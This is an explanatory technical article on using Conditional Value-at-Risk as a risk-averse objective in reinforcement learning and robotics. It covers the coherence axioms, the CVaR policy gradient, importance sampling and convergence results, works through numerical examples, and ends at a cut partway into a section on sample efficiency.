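# Conditional Value-at-Risk as an objective for policy optimisation in robotics and reinforcement learning

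## What CVaR measures and how it differs from the average

Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, measures risk by averaging the worst possible outcomes, for instance the worst 10%, and leaving out the rest. It comes from finance, where the outcomes are gains and losses on a portfolio. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have since adopted it as an objective, training a robot to do well in its worst runs rather than on average.

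An average lets good outcomes offset bad ones. A delivery robot that saves a minute on nineteen trips and hits a cyclist on the twentieth can have a better average score than a robot that never hurries, if the penalty for a collision is small enough. CVaR keeps the same penalty but changes how the scores of many trips combine into one number.

### Policies, returns and the usual objective

Reinforcement learning models a robot's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in a state *s* (the robot's position, speed and battery charge, say). The robot takes an action *a* and earns a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and the system moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. A Markovian policy uses only the current state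 to choose an action, with no memory of past rewards.

Running the policy from start to finish produces a trajectory. The sum of the rewards along it is the return:

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, while γ = 1 makes the return a plain sum of rewards. The return is random because wind, sensor noise and other road users differ from run to run, and many policies also pick their actions partly at random. A thousand runs of one policy therefore produce a range of returns.

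The standard objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return, E[*X*]. Economists call this objective risk-neutral, because it treats two policies with the same mean as equally good however different their spreads. The mean is also very convenient to compute with. The expected return from a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the expected return from wherever that step leads, so one can solve the problem backwards, one step at a time. (CVaR of the total return has no such decomposition, which makes it much harder to plan for.)

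Convenience is a poor reason to judge a policy only by its average outcome when some outcomes are crashes. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger in an autonomous car would be content to hear that the car does not crash on average. Judging a policy by its worst possible outcome is little better, because, as they point out, the car would then never leave the garage. CVaR spans the range between the average and the worst case.

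### Value-at-Risk and the tail below it

Fix a risk level α between 0 and 1. The Value-at-Risk (VaR) of the return is its α-quantile, the point where the worst α fraction of outcomes ends:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\{x : P(X \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

CVaR at level α is the mean return over the worst fraction α of runs. If returns have a continuous distribution and α = 0.1, one run in ten ends below the VaR, and the CVaR is the average of those runs. A smaller α means more caution. At α = 1, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome. Finance papers mostly measure losses instead of returns, which puts the bad tail on the right, and they write 0.90 or 0.95 for what is 0.10 or 0.05 here.

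An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between the three scores. A delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and a collision, with a reward of −100, with probability 0.05. Route B always gives a reward of 3. The mean reward is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 for A and 3 for B, so a risk-neutral robot takes A.

The CVaR of route A at α = 0.1 is the average score over the worst tenth of its runs. Collisions happen in 5% of runs, so they make up half of that tenth, and ordinary successful runs make up the other half. The CVaR is therefore halfway between −100 and 10, which is −45. Route B still scores 3, so it is much better by this measure.

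VaR at the same level does not reflect A's collisions. They occupy the lowest 5% of the distribution, so the 10% point lies among the successes and the VaR of A is 10. It would still be 10 if A had no collisions, or if the penalty for a collision were a million. Ranking the routes by VaR at α = 0.1 would therefore favour A more strongly than ranking them by the mean.

For any α of at least 0.05, the same arithmetic gives

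$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(A) = \frac{0.05 \times (-100) + (\alpha - 0.05) \times 10}{\alpha} = 10 - \frac{5.5}{\alpha}$$

This equals 3, the value of route B, when α = 5.5/7, or about 0.79.

| Risk level α | VaR of A | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Route with higher CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 10 | 4.5 | 3 | A |
| 0.79 | 10 | about 3 | 3 | tie |
| 0.5 | 10 | −1 | 3 | B |
| 0.1 | 10 | −45 | 3 | B |
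| 0.04 | −100 | −100 | 3 | B |

So it takes very little caution to switch to B here. Averaging over the worst three quarters of outcomes is enough.

CVaR also has a drawback when α is small, because improvements in the good runs don't raise it. Suppose a third route returned 3 in 80% of runs and 1,000 in the other 20%. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 3, the same as route B's, because only the worst tenth of runs enters the score.

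### Three formulas for one number

CVaR can be written in three equivalent forms that look unrelated. Each is the starting point for a different family of algorithms.

The first form averages the quantiles below α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du$$

For route A, the quantile is −100 for every *u* up to 0.05 and 10 above that. The integral up to 0.1 is 0.05 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −4.5, and dividing by 0.1 gives −45. This form suits any method that already estimates the whole distribution of returns, because it needs only the lower quantiles.

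The second form turns CVaR into a maximisation over a single extra number *y*. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived it for portfolios, and the paper appeared in the *Journal of Risk* the following year:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{y}\; \Big\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(y - X)^+\big] \Big\}$$

Here (*y* − *X*)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of *y*, or zero if it does not. One can think of *y* as a guess at where the bad tail ends. Raising *y* a little increases the first term by the same amount. It also increases the shortfall in every run that ends below *y*, so the subtracted second term grows by P(*X* < *y*)/α times that amount. The formula's value therefore rises with *y* as long as fewer than a fraction α of runs end below it, and stops rising after that. The best *y* is the α-quantile, which is VaR. At this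 *y*, the formula subtracts from VaR the average distance by which the worst runs fall below it, which gives the mean of the tail.

For route A at α = 0.1, the expression equals 0.5*y* − 50 when *y* is between −100 and 10, and 45 − 9*y* when *y* is above 10. It rises to a maximum of −45 at *y* = 10, then falls steeply. This maximising value of *y* is the VaR, which gave a misleading ranking when used alone.

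This looks like a detour, but it removed a practical obstacle. The definition of CVaR as a tail mean requires the VaR first, and VaR is awkward to handle: Rockafellar and Uryasev cite earlier work in which VaR, computed from scenarios, had many local optima as the portfolio changed. With the new formula one can skip that step and get the VaR as a by-product. The expectation is also easy to replace by samples. Given *N* recorded returns, one maximises

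$$y - \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y - X_i)^+$$

which is concave and piecewise linear in *y*, so any simple line search finds the top. Better still, one can search over the decision and over *y* at the same time, and the decision that comes out is the one with the best CVaR. For a portfolio the joint problem reduces to linear programming, whatever the distribution of returns.

Searching jointly over the policy and *y* is still valid for robots, because the formula holds for each policy separately. However, a local optimum is no longer guaranteed to be a global one. That guarantee requires the loss to be convex in the decision, and the loss is not convex in the weights of a neural network. It also requires that the decision not change the probabilities of events, but a robot's policy determines which situations the robot ends up in.

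The third form, the dual form, keeps the ordinary expectation and changes the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{Q}\; \Big\{ E_Q[X] \;:\; Q(\omega) \le \frac{P(\omega)}{\alpha} \text{ for every outcome } \omega \Big\}$$

CVaR is also the lowest expectation an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1. The adversary puts as much probability as the cap allows on the worst outcome, then on the next worst, until all of it is assigned. At α = 0.1 the cap is a factor of ten, so the chance of a collision on route A rises from 0.05 to 0.5. A success gets the remaining 0.5, and the expectation is again −45.

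In the dual form, the risk level describes how far the robot's model might underestimate the chance of a collision. The CVaR of route A at α = 0.1 is its plain average if collisions are ten times as common as the model predicts. At the switching point, α ≈ 0.79, the cap is about 1.27, which raises the collision probability from 5% to 6.4%, the rate at which the two routes have equal means. A designer who suspects that the true probability could be a little more than a quarter higher than the 5% estimate therefore has a reason to prefer B, even without a dislike of risk.

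### When returns come in lumps

For smooth distributions, CVaR is the expected return given that the return is at or below the VaR. Many accounts use this as the definition, and Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed smoothness in their first paper for simplicity. This formula can give the wrong value when a single return has a sizeable probability. Such returns are common in reinforcement learning, where a task may give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and they are unavoidable with any finite sample of trajectories.

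Route A is such a case. Its VaR at α = 0.1 is 10, and every outcome is at or below 10, so the "mean at or below the VaR" is the mean of everything: 4.5. Taking the mean strictly below the VaR leaves only the collisions and gives −100. The correct value, −45, lies between the two. The difficulty is that the worst tenth of the distribution ends in the middle of the block of successes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, deal with it by splitting the block, so that only as much of it enters the tail as the tail has room for. In terms of returns:

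$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \lambda\,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) + (1-\lambda)\,E\big[X \mid X < \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha - P(X < \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X))}{\alpha}$$

For route A, λ = (0.1 − 0.05)/0.1 = 0.5, which gives half of 10 plus half of −100, or −45. The worst tenth of 25 sampled trajectories is 2.5 trajectories, so we add the two worst returns and half of the third worst, then divide by 2.5.

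The mistake matters in practice because both of the simpler tail means behave badly. Suppose route A improved so that 89 of every 100 runs had a return of 11 instead of 10, while 6 still had a return of 10 and 5 still ended in a collision. The VaR at α = 0.1 is still 10, but now only 11% of runs end at or below it, so the mean at or below the VaR falls from 4.5 to −40. A training procedure that used this mean would treat the improvement as a sharp decline. The true CVaR correctly stays at −45, because the worst tenth of runs has not changed. The mean at or below the VaR is also unstable in α. On the original route A, it jumps from −100 to 4.5 as α goes from 0.049 to 0.051, while CVaR moves from −100 to about −97.8.

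### Coherent measures of risk

A score that drops when nothing got worse is plainly defective. Whether a measure is free of such defects in general is a question that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, made precise for finance. They proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have and called a measure with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone restate the properties for robots with the help of a fictional Robot Certification Agency, which makes the owner of a robot deposit enough money to cover whatever the robot may cost in repairs, delays and crashes. The deposit is the measured risk. Written for a score ρ of the return, where higher is better and the deposit is −ρ, the axioms are these:

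1. Monotonicity. If *X* is at least as high as *Y* in every possible outcome, then ρ(*X*) ≥ ρ(*Y*). A car that costs less than another in sun and in rain alike must not need the larger deposit.
2. Translation invariance. ρ(*X* + *c*) = ρ(*X*) + *c* for any fixed amount *c*. A certain fee of 50 raises the deposit by 50.
3. Positive homogeneity. ρ(*bX*) = *b*ρ(*X*) for any *b* ≥ 0. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the deposit by a hundred and changes nothing else.
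4. Subadditivity, so called because the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. In terms of returns, ρ(*X* + *Y*) ≥ ρ(*X*) + ρ(*Y*). Two robots that operate together need no more money than the same two robots assessed separately, since one may do well when the other fails.

CVaR, the mean and the worst case satisfy all four axioms, but VaR fails the fourth. Suppose two robots take route A, their collisions are independent, and α = 0.08. Each robot alone has a VaR of 10, so the two VaRs add up to 20. But the chance that at least one robot collides is 9.75%, which is more than 8%, so the VaR of their combined return is −90. VaR therefore makes the robots look riskier together than separately. CVaR at the same level is −58.75 for each robot, which adds up to −117.5, and about −93 for their combined return. Pooling therefore lowers the risk measured by CVaR, consistent with the axiom.

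Majumdar and Pavone give an example against VaR in which one controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, the second controller has the lower VaR, by 0.01, but the first has the lower CVaR.

Penalising variance is the other common way to make an objective risk-averse, but it violates the first axiom. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers over four equally likely disturbances. Expressed as returns, the first controller's outcomes are −1, −2, −3 and −4, and the second's are −2, −2, −3 and −4. The first is better under one disturbance and equal under the other three. The mean minus the variance is −3.75 for the first and −3.4375 for the second, so a robot with this objective chooses the second. Its lower return in the best case narrows the spread, which the objective rewards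 even though no outcome has improved. With standard deviation in place of variance, the scores are about −3.62 and −3.58, so the robot still chooses the worse controller.

| Score | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, mean, worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mean minus variance | no | yes | no | no |
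| Mean minus standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | no |

Entropic risk, in the last row, takes the exponential of the cost before averaging and is popular in control theory. Majumdar and Pavone list mean-variance as failing translation invariance as well, but the table marks it as passing. It meets their definition because adding a constant to every outcome shifts the mean by that constant and does not change the variance. Their list also shows that a penalty on spread can be coherent if it counts only deviations toward worse outcomes. The standard semi-deviation, a measure from finance, does this and meets all four axioms.

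The choice of risk measure matters little if returns are normally distributed. In that case, VaR at α = 0.1 is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations and CVaR is the mean minus about 1.75, so among options with equal means, every risk measure here favours the one with the smallest spread. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved a similar result for portfolios and used it to check their method against known answers. The measures can lead to different choices when bad outcomes are rare and severe, as they are for a robot that usually arrives but occasionally hits something.

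### The case for using such measures in robots

Majumdar and Pavone argue that any framework that assigns costs to outcomes also needs a rule for reducing a distribution of costs to one number. Roboticists had mostly picked the mean or the worst case without much discussion. When a robot that maximises the average behaves badly, the usual fix is to raise the penalty on bad outcomes until it behaves acceptably. In Majumdar and Pavone's view, this can turn into "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour if the designer is careless. Chance constraints, which cap the probability of an event such as a collision, work well when the event either happens or does not. But a chance constraint is a condition on VaR and, like VaR, does not account for how bad outcomes get beyond the threshold.

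They then add two axioms to those for coherence. The first is that pooling risks that always rise and fall together brings no benefit, and the second is that two tasks with identical distributions of cost carry identical risk. Measures that satisfy all six axioms are called distortion risk metrics. By a theorem from mathematical finance, these are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different risk levels. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1 is a distortion risk metric, and it gives route A a score of −20.25. A designer who accepts the six axioms therefore only has to choose the weights.

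Every coherent risk measure gives some robustness to wrong probabilities, because it is the lowest expected return over a set of alternative probabilities, as in the dual form above. Coherent measures differ only in which alternatives they allow. For a robot whose model of the world came from a simulator, this robustness may be as useful as caution about bad luck.

Majumdar and Pavone's argument rests on constructed examples and an analogy with banking, where, they note, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision moved from VaR to CVaR for market risk in 2014. They did not test the rival measures on a robot. The analogy is strongest when the robot's costs are sums of money, which they explicitly assume. Rewards in reinforcement learning are seldom money. More often, the designer combines progress, energy use and penalties into a reward, and the deposit then has no obvious meaning.

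Subadditivity is the axiom they doubt most. It makes sense for a fleet of robots, or for tasks that a robot could do together or separately. But a humanoid that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target can't do the two subtasks separately, so it is unclear what pooling their risks would mean, and they leave open whether low-level control needs the axiom at all. Positive homogeneity seems more doubtful than they allow. They defend it as a change of units, which is hard to dispute, but the axiom also covers real increases in the stakes, and a firm that can absorb the loss of one robot may go bankrupt if it loses ten. Monotonicity does not have these problems, and it is enough to rule out the variance penalty. The objection to VaR does not need subadditivity either, since a VaR that stays at 10 whether a collision costs a hundred or a million is a bad guide for a robot in traffic.

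## The CVaR policy gradient

To train a policy for CVaR by gradient ascent, one needs the derivative of CVaR with respect to each of the policy's weights, written together as θ. For the ordinary mean, reinforcement learning has a standard formula, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta E[X] = E\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\,(X - b)\big]$$

Here τ is a trajectory, *p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ) is its probability under the current policy, *X* is its return and the baseline *b* is any constant. The gradient of log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ), called the score, is the direction in which to move the weights to make that trajectory more likely. Training with this formula means running the policy many times and making trajectories with returns above *b* more likely and the others less likely. Because the scores average to zero over all trajectories, the choice of *b* affects only the noise in the estimate.

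One can compute the score without knowing the robot's physics. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

### Deriving the gradient

CVaR needs its own gradient formula because changing the policy's weights also moves the quantile that bounds the tail. Earlier formulas applied to problems like portfolio choice, where the decision changes the payoff but not the probabilities of events. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a formula that also applies when the decision changes those probabilities.

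Suppose the return has a density *f*(*x*; θ) on a bounded range from −*M* to *M*, and write ν for its VaR at level α. CVaR is then an integral up to the quantile:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-M}^{\nu} x\, f(x;\theta)\,dx$$

The weights affect both the density and the upper limit ν, so the Leibniz rule for differentiating an integral gives one term for each:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-M}^{\nu} x\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j}\,dx \;+\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nu\, f(\nu;\theta)\,\frac{\partial \nu}{\partial \theta_j}$$

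The second term is awkward. It contains the density at the quantile and the speed at which the quantile moves, and both are hard to estimate from samples. But the tail has probability α whatever the weights are, so the derivative of its probability is zero:

$$0 = \int_{-M}^{\nu} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j}\,dx \;+\; f(\nu;\theta)\,\frac{\partial \nu}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Solving this for the last product and substituting it above removes the moving quantile:

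$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-M}^{\nu} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j}\,(x - \nu)\,dx$$

The last step uses the likelihood-ratio trick, which also gives the ordinary policy gradient. Since ∂*f*/∂θ<sub>j</sub> = *f* · ∂log *f*/∂θ<sub>j</sub>, the integral is an expectation over the tail, and dividing by α makes it a conditional expectation.

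For a robot, nobody can write down the density of the return, but the same cancellation works on whole trajectories. The tail is then a region in the space of trajectories, and every trajectory on its moving boundary has a return of exactly ν. The result is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = E\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\,\big(X - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\big) \,\big|\, X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\big]$$

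Within the tail, *X* − VaR is never positive, so the update only makes trajectories less likely, with more weight on those further below the VaR.

It is tempting to take the ordinary policy gradient and apply it to the worst trajectories with any baseline, or none. This fails because the scores average to zero over all trajectories but not over the tail alone. Tamar and colleagues illustrate the failure with a return that is normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ shifts the whole distribution, so the true gradient is 1. Without the VaR baseline, the expected estimate is 1 − θ√(2/π), or about 1 − 0.8θ. At θ = 2 this is −0.6, which points the wrong way: most returns in the tail are then positive, so the naive method reinforces the policy's worst runs. (The paper's appendix has the opposite sign on this term, which would place the failure at negative θ.)

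### The GCVaR algorithm

Tamar and colleagues call their estimator GCVaR. It has three steps:

1. Run the current policy *N* times and record the return and the score of each trajectory.
2. Sort the returns and take the ⌈α*N*⌉-th lowest, *ṽ*, as the estimate of VaR. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
3. Add up the scores of the trajectories with returns at or below *ṽ*, weighting each by its distance from *ṽ*:

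$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,X_i \le \tilde v} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau_i)\,(X_i - \tilde v)$$

The training loop then moves the weights a small step along Δ and starts again with fresh trajectories.

If *N* = 20, α = 0.1 and the three lowest returns are −100, −12 and 4, the quantile *ṽ* is the second-lowest return, −12, because α*N* = 2. Two trajectories lie in the tail. The one at the quantile has weight zero and the other has weight (−100 + 12)/2 = −44, so only one trajectory contributes a gradient term, and the other nineteen affect the update only through *ṽ*. Later methods try to learn from the discarded trajectories too. If *N* is no larger than 1/α, the lowest return is itself the quantile, so the update is always zero.

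The estimator is biased, so its average over many batches differs from the true gradient. The sample quantile used as the baseline is a biased estimate of VaR, and an error in the baseline shifts the gradient estimate because the scores in the tail don't average to zero. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*N* and that the estimator is consistent, converging to the true gradient with probability 1 as *N* grows.

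The gradient estimate also gets noisier as α shrinks, because only about α*N* of the *N* sampled trajectories enter the average. Going from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 therefore takes ten times as many trajectories to keep the same number in the average.

The proofs assume that returns are continuous and bounded, and that the scores and the gradients of VaR and CVaR are bounded. A softmax policy, which picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features, has bounded scores if the features are bounded. For tasks with discrete rewards, Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a little smooth noise to the return. This meets the continuity assumption but does little to improve the gradient estimate. If the two worst of 20 runs are both collisions worth −100, their returns differ only by the noise, so the update is almost zero.

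### Making bad runs more common

Importance sampling reduces the noise by drawing trajectories from a different distribution *g*, in which bad runs are more frequent, and weighting each trajectory by *p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ)/*g*(τ) to correct for the change. A run that is ten times as likely under *g* as under *p*<sub>θ</sub> gets a weight of 1/10.

For CVaR the correction has to enter twice. The quantile is now the lowest return at which the weighted fraction of runs,

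$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,X_i \le x} \frac{p_\theta(\tau_i)}{g(\tau_i)},$$

reaches α. The same weights then multiply the terms of the gradient sum.

For example, suppose a simulator raises the chance of a collision on Route A from the previous section's 5% to 50%, and 10 of 20 runs end in a collision. Each collision has weight 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each success has weight 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The ten collisions have a combined weighted fraction of 0.05, and adding the first success raises it to 0.145, past α = 0.1. The estimated VaR is therefore 10, which is correct. The update now uses ten collisions, whereas ordinary sampling would give one on average.

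Tamar and colleagues choose *g* from a family of distributions with an adjustable parameter. They draw a batch of ordinary trajectories and set the parameter to minimise the estimated variance of the gradient, and they suggest repeating this only occasionally as the policy changes. Finding a suitable family usually takes domain knowledge, and for reinforcement learning they use a heuristic. Their formula for the weighted fraction is the version to implement, because their printed algorithm omits the division by *N*. Without it, when *g* equals the original distribution, the lowest return always becomes the quantile and every update is zero.

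### A first test on Tetris

Tamar and colleagues tested GCVaR on Tetris. They used the regular 10 × 20 board and seven shapes but changed the scoring so that clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points. Clearing four lines at once therefore scores four times as much as clearing them one at a time, but the player must let the stack grow to do it. Games ended after at most 1,000 steps.

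They trained two softmax policies from the same starting weights, which came from a few iterations of the ordinary policy gradient. One continued with that method, while the other used GCVaR with α = 0.05 and *N* = 1,000, which puts about fifty trajectories in the tail at each update. Both ran until they roughly converged.

The CVaR policy ended with a lower average return and a higher CVaR. Over 10,000 games with each final policy, it had fewer very low returns. The two sets of weights differed most on wells, which are columns of empty cells with filled cells on both sides. Filling a well can bring a large reward, but leaving it open raises the stack. The CVaR policy avoided deep wells more strongly, which is a sensible form of caution in this game.

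In a second comparison, at α = 0.01 with *N* = 200, the version with importance sampling converged more than twice as fast as the plain version. This is about the hardest setting in which the plain version can learn, because α*N* is 2, as in the example with 20 runs above, and so it learns from at most one trajectory per update.

In the experiment, the gradient worked on a problem with a very large state space, which Tamar and colleagues believed earlier CVaR methods could not handle. However, the experiment covered only one game, Tetris, and they had changed its scoring and length to widen the gap between the two policies. They did not try to compete with the best Tetris programs of the time, which used other methods. Their policy also had no memory of the points already scored, although the best policy for CVaR may need it.

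### Extending the gradient to all coherent risk measures

Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, reached the CVaR gradient by a shorter route that also covers every other coherent measure. They start from the dual form and write ξ(τ) for the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of a trajectory. At the adversary's best choice ξ*, small changes in ξ have no first-order effect on the result. One can therefore hold ξ* fixed and differentiate only the trajectory probabilities (economists know this as the envelope theorem). The requirement that the altered probabilities add up to 1 enters through a Lagrange multiplier λ*, and the gradient is

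$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho(X) = E\big[\xi^*(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\,(X - \lambda^*)\big]$$

plus correction terms if the adversary's other limits depend on the trajectory probabilities. For CVaR they don't. There ξ* is 1/α for every trajectory below the VaR and zero for every trajectory above it, and λ* is the VaR itself. What looked like a peculiar baseline is the multiplier on the adversary's probability budget.

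This proof does not need continuous returns. Suppose a policy takes route A with probability *p* and otherwise takes route B, which always returns 3. At α = 0.1 and for *p* up to about 0.947, the VaR is 3 and the CVaR is 3 − 51.5*p*, so its slope is −51.5. In the gradient formula, only collisions lie below the VaR. They have probability 0.05*p*, their score with respect to *p* is 1/*p*, and they fall short of the VaR by 103. The product is −5.15, and multiplying by 1/α gives −51.5, which matches the slope. Tamar, Chow and colleagues print the CVaR formula as an average over outcomes strictly beyond the VaR, which here means dividing by the probability of a collision instead of α. At *p* = 0.5 that gives −206, which has the right sign but four times the correct magnitude.

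They derive a closed formula for the gradient of some other measures, such as the mean combined with the semi-deviation. For measures with no such formula, they draw *N* trajectories and solve the adversary's problem on that sample, which is a convex program whose size grows in proportion to *N*. They then put the solver's factors and multipliers into the gradient formula. This estimate is also consistent under fairly mild conditions, which CVaR meets.

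In their numerical example, a policy chooses among three assets. The first has normally distributed returns with mean 1, the second has normally distributed returns with mean 4 and a wide spread, and the third has a heavy upper tail, with mean 3, infinite variance and no return below 1. A policy trained to maximise the mean minus the semi-deviation chose the third asset, but one trained to maximise the mean minus the standard deviation chose the first, even though the third is more likely to exceed any given return. Majumdar and Pavone's objection to penalties on spread therefore also applies to policies trained by gradient ascent.

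Tamar, Chow and colleagues also derived a gradient for nested risk, which applies a risk measure such as CVaR at every time step to the value of what follows. Their method learns a risk-adjusted value for each state, then samples trajectories using the adversary's reweighted transition probabilities. It needs a simulator that can draw several next states from any state.

### What following the gradient guarantees

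Gradient ascent stops at a local maximum, and CVaR can create suboptimal ones even in very small problems. In the example with routes A and B, the slope changes sign at *p* ≈ 0.947. Above that point the CVaR is 15*p* − 60, which rises with *p*. A policy that starts by taking route A in 97% of runs will therefore learn to take it always and end with a CVaR of −45, although always taking route B would give 3. The VaR is 10 in this region, so each run on route B replaces a return of 10 in the tail with a return of 3, which lowers the CVaR. The mean is linear in *p*, so it has no suboptimal local maximum.

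Tamar, Glassner and Mannor prove that the original method converges to a local optimum with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the number of trajectories per update grows without limit. The growth can be slow. They suggest a step size of 1/*i* and (log *i*)⁴ trajectories at update *i*, or about 2,300 trajectories at the thousandth update and 36,000 at the millionth. They kept the number fixed in the Tetris runs. Prashanth (2014), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, had already used a preliminary version of their gradient in a convergence proof. His scheme updates the VaR estimate on a faster schedule than the policy, so that the policy is nearly constant while the estimate settles.

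Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods with a risk constraint, argue that guaranteeing a global optimum is computationally impractical and that it is reasonable to aim for a local one. However, the hardness results they cite concern variance and do not show whether this holds for CVaR.

Neither proof of local convergence bounds how long convergence takes, but *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) does so for a method that learns the whole distribution of returns. The number of updates needed to bring the squared gradient norm below ε is proportional to 1/ε, provided that the learned distribution is accurate enough. A small gradient means that the objective is nearly flat at the current policy, which may still be near a local optimum that is not the global one.

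*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence to the global optimum. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR as a maximum over *y*. For a fixed *y*, the quantity to maximise is an ordinary expectation, which standard policy-gradient theory covers. If the return can take only finitely many values, it is enough to try each of them as *y* and keep the best result. In the example with routes A and B, *y* = 10 leads to route A and a value of −45, while *y* = 3 leads to route B and a value of 3, so the method chooses route B over the false peak at route A.

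Their algorithm trains one policy for all values of *y*, and the policy takes the reward collected so far as an input. With exact value estimates, the bound on its average shortfall from the optimum over *K* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*, but grows with the number of possible returns and with 1/α. In a two-step test problem, their neural-network policies first stalled at a memoryless policy after about 2,000 steps, then reached the best possible CVaR after about 8,000. The guarantee does not cover GCVaR with an ordinary memoryless policy, and it covers a robot with continuous returns only if the returns are rounded.

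*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) bounds the error of a CVaR gradient in a Bayesian setting and shows that the method converges in a finite number of steps. The method estimates gradients by perturbing the policy's parameters. One term of the error bound grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so the bound is weak for large networks. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) proves global convergence for value iteration and Q-learning, which do not use policy gradients, and tests them only on problems small enough for their values to fit in a table.

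*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) identifies a weakness in the likelihood-ratio estimator. As a policy becomes nearly deterministic, the mean squared size of the estimate can grow without limit or shrink to zero, depending on how the policy's weights determine its probabilities. With two actions, one of which has probability *p*, the mean squared score is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) if the weight is *p* itself, and this grows without limit as *p* approaches 0 or 1. With a softmax policy it is *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks to zero, so learning stalls. The paper proposes differentiating through the rewards along each path instead of through the probabilities, which keeps the gradients bounded near deterministic policies if the policy's derivatives are bounded. The method applies to stopping problems, in which the only decision is when to stop.

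## Making the CVaR gradient use more of the data

The GCVaR update from the previous section leaves most of its trajectories unused. With 400 trajectories and α = 0.05, at most 19 contribute a gradient term. Each of the other 381 takes just as long to collect and, on a physical robot, causes just as much wear. Researchers have proposed several ways to learn from the unused trajectories. Most of these methods also address two less obvious faults of the tail-only gradient.

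### Waste, blindness and flat tails

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that drawing every trajectory from the tail, with the quantile known exactly, would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05.

The trajectories that GCVaR discards are often the most instructive. It ignores a high return whether the robot was lucky or chose better actions, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. Their example is the Guarded Maze, which has a short path to the goal through a guarded zone and a long path around it. The robot earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard penalises any robot that enters the zone, with the penalty drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32. In the worst 5% of trips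 along the short path, the penalty averages about 76 points, so the long path is much better at α = 0.05. GCVaR failed to learn to take it. Up to half of the episodes in a batch took the long path, but none of them was ever among the worst 5%, so they never affected the policy.

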